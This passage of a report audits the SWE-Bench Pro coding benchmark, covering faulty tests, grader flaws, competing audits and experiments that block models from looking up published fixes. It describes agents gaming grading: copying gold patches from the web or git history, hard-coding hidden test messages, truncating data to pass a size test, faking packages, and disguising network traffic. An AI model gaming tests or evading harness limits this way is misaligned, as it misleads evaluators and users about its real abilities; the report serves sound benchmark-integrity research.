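The task probably qualified for the benchmark because the developers changed existing tests to match a new way of calling the registration code. The old code does not accept the new kind of call, so the edited tests would fail on the old code and pass on the new code. The benchmark requires only this of a fail-to-pass test, so the task could enter even though no test checked its main request, registering without an email.

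Other tasks accept solutions that are almost empty. One vuls task involves a port scan, which checks which network connections a computer accepts. A solution passes with a stub in place of the scan, meaning a function that has the right name but does none of the work. A flipt task requires a cache, which saves results so that the program does not have to fetch them again, but its tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong. Dan and colleagues note that a solution passes if its `getJSON` function always returns false and its `setJSON` function does nothing, even though such a cache never saves or returns anything.

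In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models' passing solutions are incomplete. They collected 4,487 passing solutions from five coding benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro. For each solution, a software agent wrote new tests based on the request and kept only those that the gold patch passed. A second agent then removed any test that demanded something the request did not. Of the 4,487 solutions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests.

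That share covers all five benchmarks together, so it is not an estimate for SWE-Bench Pro. It also depends on a language model's judgment of what each request implied. But the failures are easier to check than a reviewer's opinion, because anyone can rerun the new tests and the gold patch passes all of them.

Some of the incomplete solutions resulted from oversights, while others exploited the tests. For example, a test in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, checked that one piece of compressed data was smaller than another but didn't decompress either. A model wrote code that cut off the end of the data whenever it was too long, which met the size limit but made the data unreadable.

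### Faults in the grading setup

A solution can get the wrong grade even when the request and the tests agree. The grader has to add the hidden tests to the model's version of the code, run them in a working environment and read the results correctly. OpenAI's four categories do not cover errors in these steps, but they are common: Dan and colleagues put more of the tasks they repaired or discarded under this heading than under any other. Most of the documented faults fail correct solutions:

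- Some flipt tests read data files that the environment lacks. The gold patch can still pass if it includes the files, and Dan and colleagues found gold patches that contained test data of this sort. A model's solution has no reason to include them.
- In qutebrowser, a web browser controlled from the keyboard, a correct change can alter a version string that has nothing to do with the request, and some tests then fail.
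- A test for Teleport, which controls access to servers, needs a program called SoftHSM that imitates a secure device for storing keys. The environment doesn't have SoftHSM, so the test never runs, and the grader counts it as a failure.
- Sixteen of the tasks that the repair team discarded list a whole file of tests as required, instead of the particular tests that check the change. Any unrelated or unreliable test in the file can then fail a correct solution.
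- For tasks in Go, the grader ran the tests for the entire repository, which sometimes used up the available memory or time.

A flipt task shows how a grader can reject a solution for being thorough. The task is to replace an old setting with a new one. Every correct solution also updates `advanced.yml`, a sample file that shows all of the program's settings. The hidden tests come with their own edit to the same file. The original grader tried to apply this edit to the model's version and recorded a failure because the text no longer matched. In total, 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed because of clashes like this. The repair team changed the grader so that it first restores any file the hidden tests need to edit. The same solution from Claude Opus 5 then passed.

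The grading setup could also pass solutions that did not work. The original grader ran the tests in the environment where the agent had just worked, and it restored the test files but not the programs that run them. Dan and colleagues showed the flaw with a script that received full credit by replacing the `python3` program with one that prints "PASSED", leaving the project's code unchanged. In a few real runs, models that could not download a software package made a fake one outside their submitted changes, and passed. Those solutions failed when the team applied the submitted changes to a clean copy of the environment and ran the tests there.

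### Why tests from pull requests make poor general graders

Most of the faults in requests and tests arise because the benchmark judges every possible solution with tests that developers wrote to confirm one particular change, a cause that OpenAI identified.

A test that depends on a function's name is convenient for the developers, because they chose the name and can update the test if they change it. The test doesn't need to cover everything either, because other people read the code before the project accepts it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, studied this review with four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers looked at 296 changes written by AI and decided whether to accept each one or ask for corrections. Their possible reasons for asking for corrections included failures of the core function, damage to other code and poor code quality.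 METR concluded that many changes that pass the benchmark's tests would not be merged into the projects. A benchmark that uses the tests without the review therefore leaves out part of the standard that the projects apply.

SWE-Bench Pro's automatic check could not reveal the problem, because it required only that the old code fail the tests and the gold patch pass them. An unfair test can meet both conditions. The gold patch for the vuls task contains the private helper, and the gold patch for the flipt operator contains the bug, so both patches pass their tests. The check also does not use the request, so only the human writers and reviewers could detect a mismatch between the request and the tests.

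Yao and colleagues give a formal description of what a well-made task looks like. Let B(T) be the set of behaviors that the tests check, B(P) the behaviors that the prompt requires, and B(G) the behaviors of the gold patch. In a well-formed task, each set lies inside the next:

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The tests then check only what the prompt requires, and the gold patch does everything the prompt requires. It may also make choices the prompt leaves open, such as the wording of an error message.

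Running the tests on the gold patch shows only that B(T) lies inside B(G). OpenAI's categories describe different ways a task can still misgrade a solution. If a test is overly strict or the prompt is underspecified, the tests check something that the gold patch does but the prompt does not require, so B(T) extends outside B(P). If the prompt is misleading, it requires something that the gold patch does not do, such as printing a single space, so B(P) extends outside B(G). If the tests have low coverage, the sets can be nested correctly, but B(T) is much smaller than B(P), so an incomplete solution can pass by getting only the tested part right.

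If these faults come from reusing old tests, they should be rarer in tasks that people write or screen with the tests in mind. Ding found this pattern in four other benchmarks. A third or more of the tasks had tests that depended on unstated details when the requests were release notes or summaries written by a language model, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests.

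This gives some support to OpenAI's call for purpose-built benchmarks, which its own audit did not test, but only for one kind of fault. Ding's method looks for names, file paths and exact values that a test needs but the request omits. It cannot show whether the tests check enough of the requested behavior, and the DeepSWE example shows that a purpose-built benchmark's tests can check too little.

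### How added requirements can overcorrect

Scale AI added requirements to the requests to make the old tests fair, and Deng and colleagues meant these requirements to leave the implementation open. But the full Open Library request does much more than describe behavior. Snorkel AI counts 6,008 characters in it and about 39 code symbols, such as the names of functions and files. The requirements specify which function must fetch and save the Google Books data, which file it belongs in and which existing method it must use to save the results. They also name the function that must replace the older Amazon-only code in another script. The interface section adds a class that collects Amazon identifiers in batches of up to 10. These details leave a programmer few design decisions. Snorkel AI contrasts the request with one that has 639 characters and no code symbols. The company has an interest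 in this contrast because it is promoting its own benchmark, but the text of the Open Library request supports the criticism.

Some of these details are necessary because the tests call certain functions by name, but others are not tested. In one task from Tutanota, an encrypted email service, the tests check the main function but not the extra implementation details in the requirements, so a model can pass without following them.

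Under a strict reading, that pass is a false positive, because the solution does not do everything the request demanded. Each untested requirement can therefore turn a reasonable set of tests into a low-coverage one, so the attempt to prevent false negatives creates false positives. Whether they matter depends on the requirement. Users would notice if they still needed an email address to register, but not if the code had a different internal structure. This may be one reason OpenAI's engineers and agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests.

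Too much detail can also give away part of the solution. Another Tutanota request told the model to update the error-handling block around a call to `aes256Decrypt` in the function `decrypt`, but finding that place in the code was part of the work. Dan and colleagues rewrote the request to describe only the required behavior, which is to convert errors raised by the cryptography library into an error type of the application's own. The original version raises scores by making the task easier than its designers intended, but it doesn't cause wrong grades, because the solutions that pass are correct.

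Reviewers often disagree about how much detail gives away the solution. The repair team's engineers rejected the complaints about 45 flagged tasks and left the tasks unchanged. Of these, 26 had been flagged for giving away the solution.

The engineers followed the rule that if a hidden test checks a behavior the gold patch adds, the request must state that behavior, but not how the gold patch implements it. For the `Sample.app` task, adding one sentence about the expected name was enough. The rule does not work when a test depends on how the developers happened to write their code. Stating that requirement would give the solution away, and leaving it out would cause correct solutions to fail, so the team discarded those tasks.

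## Outside audits of the same benchmark

Outside reviewers reported faults in SWE-Bench Pro months before OpenAI published its audit, and other groups have examined the benchmark since. OpenAI did not release its labels for individual tasks, so these reviews are the main check on its estimate. All found serious faults, but they measured different things, and two early reviews differed on whether the tests are mostly too lenient or too strict.

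### The LessWrong review

Jonathan Gabor wrote the February 2026 LessWrong review of 100 random tasks in reply to OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. He agreed that SWE-bench Verified often rejects correct solutions, but considered SWE-Bench Pro much worse and asked readers to "please, please, do not switch."

The method came from Gabor's earlier audit of Terminal-Bench 2, another benchmark for AI agents, described in *Every Benchmark is Broken*. Gabor gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. Claude rated 15 tasks at 3 or lower. Gabor reviewed these and found the tests inadequate in ten and adequate in two, but lacked the expertise to judge the other three. Gabor thought the higher-rated tasks were generally fine, but did not count the faults that Claude had missed.

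For SWE-Bench Pro, Gabor also had Claude look for tests that were too strict. The post gives examples but no overall defect rate. In it, Gabor describes both lenient tests and "requirements inflation" (his term for excess implementation detail in the requests) as the most common fault. He apparently meant that leniency was the most common fault in the tests and inflation the most common in the requests.

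These two findings overlap because untested details also make the tests look incomplete. A reviewer who ignored unimportant details would probably have found fewer lenient tests. Gabor was a research fellow at Fulcrum, which makes a system for AI audits of this kind, and disclosed this in the Terminal-Bench post.

A commenter under the LessWrong review later reported auditing the whole benchmark. The commenter estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the request or existing code was ambiguous, or because the tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names the original developers chose. This estimate would mean roughly 110 to 175 unsolvable tasks in the public split.

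The commenter does not explain the method or why the range is so wide, so the comment is weak evidence by itself. But the range excludes tests that are too lenient, so it is closer to OpenAI's result than it looks. Without these low-coverage tests, OpenAI's two reviews come to roughly 23% and 25% of the public split, near the top of the commenter's range.

### Datacurve's study of graded attempts

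In May 2026, Datacurve, a startup that sells coding data, released its own benchmark, DeepSWE, along with a study of SWE-Bench Pro's grader. The study examined how often the grader gave the wrong verdict on a real attempt, rather than whether a task looked faulty.

According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations on every task three times. That makes 900 attempts per benchmark if all of them finished. A language model then judged whether each attempt had solved the task, and Datacurve compared those judgments with the grader's.

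| Benchmark | Correct solution rejected | Wrong solution accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% | About 32% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The two error rates can be added to give the total of about 32% only if both are shares of all attempts, so 24% is not the share of correct solutions that the grader rejected. On this reading, the judge accepted about 15 percentage points more of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts than the grader did. Some of the wrongly accepted attempts had copied the published fix, which is a separate problem from weak tests.

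All 30 attempts at a task face the same tests, so one bad test can produce many errors, and the effective sample is smaller than 900. The 95% margin of error around 32% is between about 3 and 17 percentage points in either direction. It would be about 3 points if the attempts were independent, and about 17 if each task's attempts were either all graded correctly or all graded wrongly, which would leave only 30 independent observations.

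The result also depends on the judge. A language model may accept a solution because the main idea is right and miss a small error that stops it from working. Faros AI found this problem in its own judge. Of the 152 failed solutions that the judge had scored highly, 12% had mechanical faults such as broken imports and 9% were incomplete or contained placeholders, which the company considered the judge's mistakes. Only about 35, or 7% of all 509 solutions in the study, were working solutions with a different design. That share is far below Datacurve's 24%, although Faros AI would have missed any working solution that its judge scored poorly.

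If Datacurve's judge routinely excused failed solutions, it should have done so on DeepSWE too, but it accepted solutions that the benchmark had failed in only 1.1% of verdicts there. This suggests that much of the 24% reflects a real difference between the benchmarks, though failures on DeepSWE may also be easier to recognize. Its reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, so a failed attempt may be missing a large part of the work.

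Yao and colleagues found strong evidence against the claim that DeepSWE's grader almost never accepts a wrong solution. They wrote new tests for solutions that had already passed, and confirmed faults in 1,240 of 2,848 from DeepSWE. That is 20% of all 6,236 attempts in their DeepSWE data, compared with Datacurve's 0.3%. For SWE-Bench Pro, they confirmed faults in 219 of 751 passing solutions, or 15% of 1,462 attempts, compared with Datacurve's 8.5%.

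The attempts came from different models and runs, so the figures need not match exactly. DeepSWE's requests are also less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, which leaves more room to argue over what they imply. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 0.3% and 20%. More likely, Datacurve's judge overlooked errors that only a new test would reveal. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on building graders for agent tasks, audited the official graders of several benchmarks, including DeepSWE. It found some faults that made the graders too strict, but more that made them too lenient.

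Datacurve had a commercial reason to make SWE-Bench Pro look unreliable, because it was launching a rival benchmark. VentureBeat noted that Datacurve had published its tasks, the logs of the attempts and its evaluation software, so others can check its work. VentureBeat also pointed out that Scale AI sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks.

Datacurve also found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in more than 80% of attempts on DeepSWE, but in only 28% and 18% of attempts, respectively, on SWE-Bench Pro. The instructions for each SWE-Bench Pro task told agents not to modify the tests. If the agents took this as a reason not to write tests at all, the instruction discouraged a habit that helps programmers catch mistakes. An audit of the grading would not detect this problem, because the code that failed would actually be wrong.

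### An audit with public labels

Two researchers at Purdue University published labels for all 731 public tasks in November 2026. For each task, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* whether the tests for the requested change would accept every correct solution written by competent developers who know the repository and have read the request, but not the tests or the gold patch.

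Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored each task from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 means every reasonable solution would pass the tests. A score of 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid results, such as one wording of an error message. A score of 4 means the tests depend on how the programmer wrote the code, for example by calling a private function. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models scored it 3 or 4.

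This rule flagged 258 tasks, or 35% of the public split. The lower of the two scores was 3 for 143 of them and 4 for the other 115.

Unlike OpenAI, Aggarwal and Hu measured how often their method made mistakes. They tested it on tasks that people had already assessed, none of which they had used to develop their instructions to the models. The two models together flagged 100 of 112 tasks with tests known to be too strict, and 4 of 94 tasks that appeared to be fine. They detected overly strict tests less often on SWE-Bench Pro, in 35 of 45 tasks, perhaps because its longer requests specify more of what the tests check. When Aggarwal and Hu repeated an identical run on 138 other tasks, the decision changed for six.

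All 94 of the apparently fine tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, so the rate of false alarms on SWE-Bench Pro is unknown. This matters because a simple correction makes the final estimate depend heavily on it:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With 35% of the public tasks flagged, a detection rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 4% would mean that about 42% of them have overly strict tests. If the false-alarm rate on SWE-Bench Pro were 20%, the estimate would fall to about 26%.

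The method probably flags more tasks than OpenAI would call broken, for two reasons. It flags a task if a single check rejects one reasonable solution, even if most developers would choose what the test expects. The four apparently fine tasks that the models flagged had checks like this, and nearly all the leading agents still passed them. The models also could not read the repository, which OpenAI's agents used to tell harmless gaps in a request from serious ones.

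Aggarwal and Hu checked their flags by running code, though only for SWE-bench Verified. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict requirements in flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests for the requested change, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets some extra solutions pass, so they also had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged. On those tests, 29% of the failed solutions passed. The difference is good evidence that the flags identify unfair tests. It doesn't show that every newly passing solution was correct, because some could have been wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checked.

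### Why the percentages do not line up

The audits differ in what they counted, how they chose it and who judged it, so their headline results are not repeated measurements of the same thing, even though they are often close to 30%.

| Audit | What it counted | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor, February 2026 | 100 random tasks | Claude | No overall rate; lenient tests were the most common fault in the tests |
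| LessWrong commenter | Tasks in the whole set | Not stated | 15–24% unsolvable |
| Datacurve, May 2026 | Up to 900 attempts at 30 random tasks | A language model | 24% correct but rejected, 8.5% wrong but accepted |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | All 731 public tasks, with close review of 286 | Agents and a researcher; separately, engineers | 27.4% and 34.1% broken |
| Yao and colleagues, October 2026 | 751 passing attempts | New tests written and reviewed by agents | 29.2% failed to meet the request |
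| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 731 public tasks | Two language models | 35% with overly strict tests |

The difference between counting tasks and counting attempts has the largest effect. The grader still judges many attempts at a broken task correctly, since a wrong solution will usually fail an overly strict test too. Suppose 30% of tasks are broken, and the grader gives the wrong verdict on half of the attempts at those tasks and on none of the others. It would then misgrade 15% of all attempts. To reach Datacurve's 32% under the same assumption, about 64% of tasks would have to be broken.

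Taken at face value, Datacurve's 32% therefore implies many more faulty tasks than the 30% OpenAI found. The small sample of 30 tasks or a judge that was too generous to failed solutions could explain the difference. OpenAI's filter may also have missed faulty tasks, and its categories leave out faults in the grading software.

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 public tasks (66%). In 190 of these (26% of the public tasks), the main fault was one that OpenAI would have counted: an unstated requirement, a contradiction between the request and the tests, or tests that checked too little. In another 247, the main fault was in the grading setup or the software environment. The estimated share of faulty tasks can therefore be 26% or 66%, depending on which faults are counted.

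Matching numbers can also be coincidental. In the last round of their project, Dan and colleagues' two audits flagged 200 tasks, the same number that OpenAI's agents and researcher had judged broken. But the two groups were counting different things at different stages of repair. By that round, engineers had already revised tasks that an earlier audit had flagged, and they later left 43 of the 200 unchanged.

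*AgentSeal*, an audit posted on the Hugging Face forum, found text from the gold patch in other public repositories for 234 of the 731 tasks. This is another 32% figure, but it measures how widely the answers have spread and is unrelated to grading. The post warns against treating it as a contamination rate.

Even a task-by-task comparison would have to check whether the audits found the same fault in each task, because an auditor can flag a broken task for something that isn't wrong with it. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study in which Jongwon Park tested automated auditors against faults that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. In that study, counting every flagged task as a success overstated the auditors' detection rate by up to 54 percentage points.

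### Too lenient or too strict

Gabor found mainly lenient tests, while Datacurve found that the grader rejected correct work almost three times as often as it accepted wrong work. Both can be right because they measured different things. Gabor compared requests with tests, so a missing check counted as a fault even if no model had exploited it. In Datacurve's study, a missing check mattered only when a model left out the unchecked part, and competent models often complete the whole task.

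An overly strict test affects attempts more directly than a lenient one, because it can fail a model that did the whole job. A benchmark could therefore have more tasks with lenient tests than with strict ones and still produce more false negatives than false positives.

The other evidence mostly suggests that overly strict tests affect more tasks than lenient ones. OpenAI's reviewers named low coverage as the main fault in a minority of the broken tasks. Dan and colleagues classified 141 tasks under unstated requirements and 15 under contradictions, compared with 34 under insufficient tests. Aggarwal and Hu did not look for lenient tests, so their 35% figure for strictness can't be used to tell which fault is more common.

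Datacurve probably understated the benchmark's leniency, though. Using tests that anyone can rerun, Yao and colleagues found incomplete solutions in 15% of all SWE-Bench Pro attempts, nearly twice Datacurve's rate.

The balance between false negatives and false positives also changes as models improve. When a model passes 80% of tasks, as the best ones did by July 2026, false negatives can affect at most 20% of its attempts, which is less than the 24% in Datacurve's sample. The other 80% could contain false positives, so the strongest models have more passes that could be wrong than failures. Strict tests can still hide a good deal of a weaker model's ability.

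### Scale AI's response

The LessWrong commenter used the benchmark's code repository to report the faults and received no reply. VentureBeat's article on the Datacurve study includes no response from Scale AI, but it mentions an earlier public report in the same repository about agents finding the published fix.

Scale AI responded in detail in October 2026, when Dan and colleagues published the repaired version. They acknowledged widespread faults and removed the instruction against editing tests. They also argued that a benchmark needs maintenance as models advance, because better agents encounter problems that earlier ones never did.

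This explains why some faults, but not all, went unnoticed at launch, when many attempts ended before producing a solution. Anyone who compared the requests with the tests could have noticed the flipt test that requires the wrong answer and the NodeBB tests that always supply an email address. Gabor had published both examples in February.

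## Experiments that blocked access to the published fixes

A model can pass a SWE-Bench Pro task by looking up the fix that the project's developers published, called the gold patch, instead of solving the task itself. A faithful copy of the gold patch passes every required test, so the grade doesn't show where the solution came from. OpenAI's audit did not cover this kind of copying.

Several groups have measured models' retrieval of published fixes by reading the models' logs or by blocking the sources where models found the fixes. Blocking access lowered two models' scores by 14 and 21 percentage points but barely changed another's. In the two cases with enough data to check, the model could solve most of the tasks for which it had copied a fix without access to that fix.

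### Where models found the fixes

The public split comes from open-source projects, so most of its answers are on the web. *AgentSeal* estimated that about 75% of the gold patches appear in the projects' default branches, the main versions of their code. It also found 148 tasks (20.2%) whose hidden test code is visible in the original pull request.

Early versions of the test environment also contained the fixes. Each task came with a copy of the project's history. Returning the code to the older commit did not delete the newer ones, so the fix could remain on the machine where the model was working. Dan and colleagues trace the first report of this leak to SWE-bench in 2025. Users then reported it in SWE-Bench Pro's code repository in 2025 and again in 2026.

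CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls looking up published fixes during a task "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from contamination in training. Choosing recent tasks does not prevent it, because a model can look up a fix that developers published after its training ended. When CAISI searched its logs from SWE-bench Verified in late 2025, it found only two solutions that relied on newer code from the web, both by OpenAI's o3, far fewer than the experiments of 2026 found.

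### Cursor's experiment

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool and a coding model called Composer. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended work. Jain had a software agent audit 731 trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" effort setting. A trajectory is the full log of a model's steps on a task.

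The auditor read the request and the trajectory, then decided whether the model had retrieved the known fix or worked out its own. It did not see the grade, so it could not treat a pass as a sign of copying.

The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. In 57% of all trajectories, the model found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project history stored with the task. Some of these trajectories must have failed, because 63% of the successes is only about 55% of all trajectories. A near copy can fail if a hidden test depends on a detail the model changed.

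A few cases were more blatant. One agent found a web page that showed a benchmark's hidden tests and gold patches. Another obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the exact error message they required.

Jain also describes how a model can come to suspect that an answer exists. One task from SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the copy of jq on its machine was newer than the fix, and the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution.

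Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, so the 63% figure depends on one system's reading of the logs. The second part of the experiment does not depend on the auditor. Cursor ran the benchmark again with a stricter harness that closed both routes:

- It replaced the project's history with a single commit containing the starting code, and restored the original history only for grading.
- It denied network access, except to approved sites that supply software packages.

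Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor blocked both routes to the fixes at once, so the scores do not show how much each one contributed, although the auditor's counts suggest that the web mattered more for Opus 4.8.

Cursor measured the 87.1% itself. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.8 With Gains in Coding and Honesty* (2026). Anthropic's score is closer to Cursor's result with access blocked, so the 14-point drop does not mean that Anthropic's score was 14 points too high.

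### How many solutions depended on the fix

Opus 4.8's score fell by only 14.1 points in the second run, although retrieved successes, 63% of the total, had made up about 54.9 of its earlier 87.1 points. Counting only the other 37% of its successes, for a score of about 32%, would therefore give the model too little credit.

If the audited trajectories are the ones that scored 87.1%, and every pass lost when access was blocked was one where the model had retrieved the published fix, then the model solved about 74% of those retrieved-fix tasks without the fix (40.8 of 54.9 percentage points). It would have retrieved about 401 fixes and needed about 103 of them.

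The true share could be lower because Jain reports only totals. If the model passed some tasks in the second run that it had failed in the first, those gains would hide further losses. But only 12.9% of the tasks had failed the first time, which limits the possible gains. Even if the model had passed all of those tasks on the second run and kept every pass that it had earned without retrieval, the remaining successes would come to:

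73.0 − (87.1 − 54.9) − 12.9 = 27.9 points

So the model could solve at least half of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix, and probably about three-quarters.

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI later made a more direct count while repairing the benchmark. They found 351 solved tasks on which an unnamed leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them (68%) and failed the other 114. This count compares the same tasks with and without GitHub access, so gains on other tasks cannot offset the losses. It gives a somewhat lower share than the estimate from Cursor's totals but supports the same conclusion.

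Some of the 114 losses may be due to chance, since a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. But chance should also turn some failures into passes. In another repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocking access turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Some of the losses, however, reflect broken tasks rather than a lack of ability. A copied gold patch passes even tests that reject other correct solutions, so a model that loses access to the patch can fail these tasks despite solving them correctly. Neither Cursor's totals nor the 351-task count shows how many of the lost passes were on such tasks.

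### Why the results differ between models

Jain concluded that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often than older ones, though GPT models generally had smaller gaps between their scores with and without access. On SWE-bench Multilingual, blocking access lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 9.1 points at its highest effort setting but only 3.8 at the "high" setting. GPT-5.5's score fell by 3.4 points at its highest tested setting.

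Datacurve had found a difference between model families a month earlier, when it studied the grader. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each took the fix from the stored history in more than 12% of their reviewed SWE-Bench Pro attempts. Gemini models did so in about 1% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. These figures come from only about 90 attempts per model, on 30 tasks.

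At Amazon's AWS AI Labs, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured how much the stored history raised scores. They removed the commits that came after each task's starting point. Their results differ from both Cursor's and Datacurve's:

| Experiment | Model | What the harness blocked | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | All history, most of the internet | −14.1 points |
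| Jain | Composer 2.5 | All history, most of the internet | −20.7 points |
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.6 | All history, most of the internet | Less than 1 point |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Later history | −6.9 points |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Later history | −3.7 points |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Later history | −3.3 points |

Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points in one experiment and less than one point in the other, even though Cursor blocked more. The instructions given to the models may explain the difference. Jain notes that models tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models performed better in their harness when given a target such as 50 or more tool calls. Such a target could also have encouraged a model to search more widely.

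Datacurve's count for Opus 4.6 is easier to reconcile with Cursor's small drop. A model can retrieve the fix in a quarter of its passes and still lose few points when retrieval is blocked, if it could have solved most of those tasks anyway. The drop in score measures how much the model depended on copied fixes rather than how often it copied them.

Datacurve found no retrieval in about 90 attempts by GPT-5.4, but the model's loss of 3.3 points is only mildly surprising, because the true retrieval rate could still be up to about 3%, or higher if the 30 tasks were unrepresentative.

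Later tests also give reason to doubt that retrieval occurs mainly in Claude models. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, by Rajendhran, describes an audit by Superconductor, a company that sells a workspace for coding agents. Superconductor had built a benchmark from ten pull requests in its own code. In 49 of 339 runs, the agent retrieved the developers' solution. It copied the solution in 32 of these runs and consulted it while writing its own in the other 17. Versions of Grok 4.5 accounted for 20 of the 49 runs, versions of GPT-5.6 for 16, and Claude Fable 5 for one.

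Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, when given network access, contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%) and downloaded the task's own project in 25. Cursor had found web retrieval in 57% of trajectories from the older Opus 4.8. The two groups used different harnesses, so the difference may not be due to the models. Still, the results make it less likely that retrieval rises steadily with each new Claude model.

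### The Center for AI Safety's corrections

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organization, had closed the same routes in April 2026, when it added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard of model scores. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that an agent with unrestricted command-line access could find the fix in the stored history or download the corrected code. CAIS published trajectories in which agents had done so.

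CAIS's corrected environment gave the model a new Git history with one starting commit, restored the original history only for grading, and blocked GitHub's main addresses. CAIS released this version, but warned that the standard copies of the benchmark in Harbor, the software it used to run the tests, might still have the leak. It also warned that stronger models might find ways around its corrections.

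Blocking a list of addresses leaves the rest of the web open, including any other site with a copy of the code. Scale AI's repaired version instead lets the agent contact only the server that runs the model. In one test, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to that server, and the harness blocked it.

CAIS compared its results with the developers' published scores, but the comparison does not measure retrieval of the published fixes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the corrected environment, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, below the 57.7% OpenAI had reported, but rose to 54.7% when CAIS switched to OpenAI's Codex harness. GPT-5.4 mini gained more than 12 points from the same switch. Measuring the effect of blocking access requires keeping the model, harness and settings the same, as Cursor did for each model.

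### What blocking access cannot remove or preserve

A model that memorized a fix during training can still reproduce it when access to the published fixes is blocked. Dan and colleagues state this limit for their own setup, and it also applies to Cursor's 73.0% figure. Reducing the effect of memorization requires other methods. For example, *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper about a newer coding benchmark, reports that Anthropic calculated Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores without the tasks that its memorization screens had flagged.

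Blocking can also remove information that a programmer would legitimately use. Cursor and CAIS hid the project's entire history, including old commits that might explain why the code works as it does. Superconductor used a less drastic method, removing only the later history and keeping the earlier commits. The research group Epoch AI does the same in its tests on the older benchmark, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

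Blocking web access has a similar drawback. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes tests without web access, in which some requests link to issues or images that the model cannot open. The researchers accepted this because they considered leaked answers the greater risk. They also barred agents from inspecting the project's history, and if a harness could not enforce the ban, they failed any successful run that broke it. Such a rule can fail agents for ordinary work. For example, all 339 of Superconductor's runs used version-control software, but only 49 retrieved a solution.

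Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave several leading models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, with no network access and no trace of the fixes. Nearly every model still searched for the answer on some tasks, mostly the hardest ones. Gui thinks models learned this shortcut during training in environments that leaked answers. Searching leaves less time for the task itself, so scores with access blocked may slightly understate what models could do if they didn't search.

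Cursor had a commercial interest in the result. Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and gives Cursor's own CursorBench as an example. Cursor also competes with Anthropic, whose model produced the headline figure. But Jain reported that Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest drop, and said that the company therefore does not treat its standard score as reliable. This makes his measurements more believable, but it does not establish that private code solves the problem. Superconductor's tasks came from its own code, and agents still found the answers in the history and through GitHub.

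### Whether looking up a fix is cheating

A good programmer checks whether someone has already fixed a bug before spending a day on it, and an agent that does the same could save its user time and money. VentureBeat made a similar argument about Datacurve's results, suggesting that Claude's behavior could be a sign of how well it explores its surroundings. Some real jobs consist of copying a fix from a newer version of a program into an older one.

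Jain replies that the right amount of access depends on what a test is meant to measure. Some tests should include the web and the project's history, because using them well is part of the job. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model is supposed to write a change as if nobody had made it yet, so open access turns part of the test into a search for the existing change. Jain wants evaluators to decide which ability they are testing, set up the harness to match, and report the setup along with the score.

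CAISI gives the stronger reason for excluding the later fix. An agent working on a new bug has no existing solution to copy, so a score that depends on copying will not predict how it performs on new bugs. This reason does not apply to documentation, older commits or discussions from before the fix, which a programmer could have read at the time.

The experiment also does not show whether the models broke any rules. Jain does not report that Cursor told them to avoid published fixes, and without that instruction, using them may have been allowed. Even then, the score would be a poor measure of whether a model could write the fix itself.

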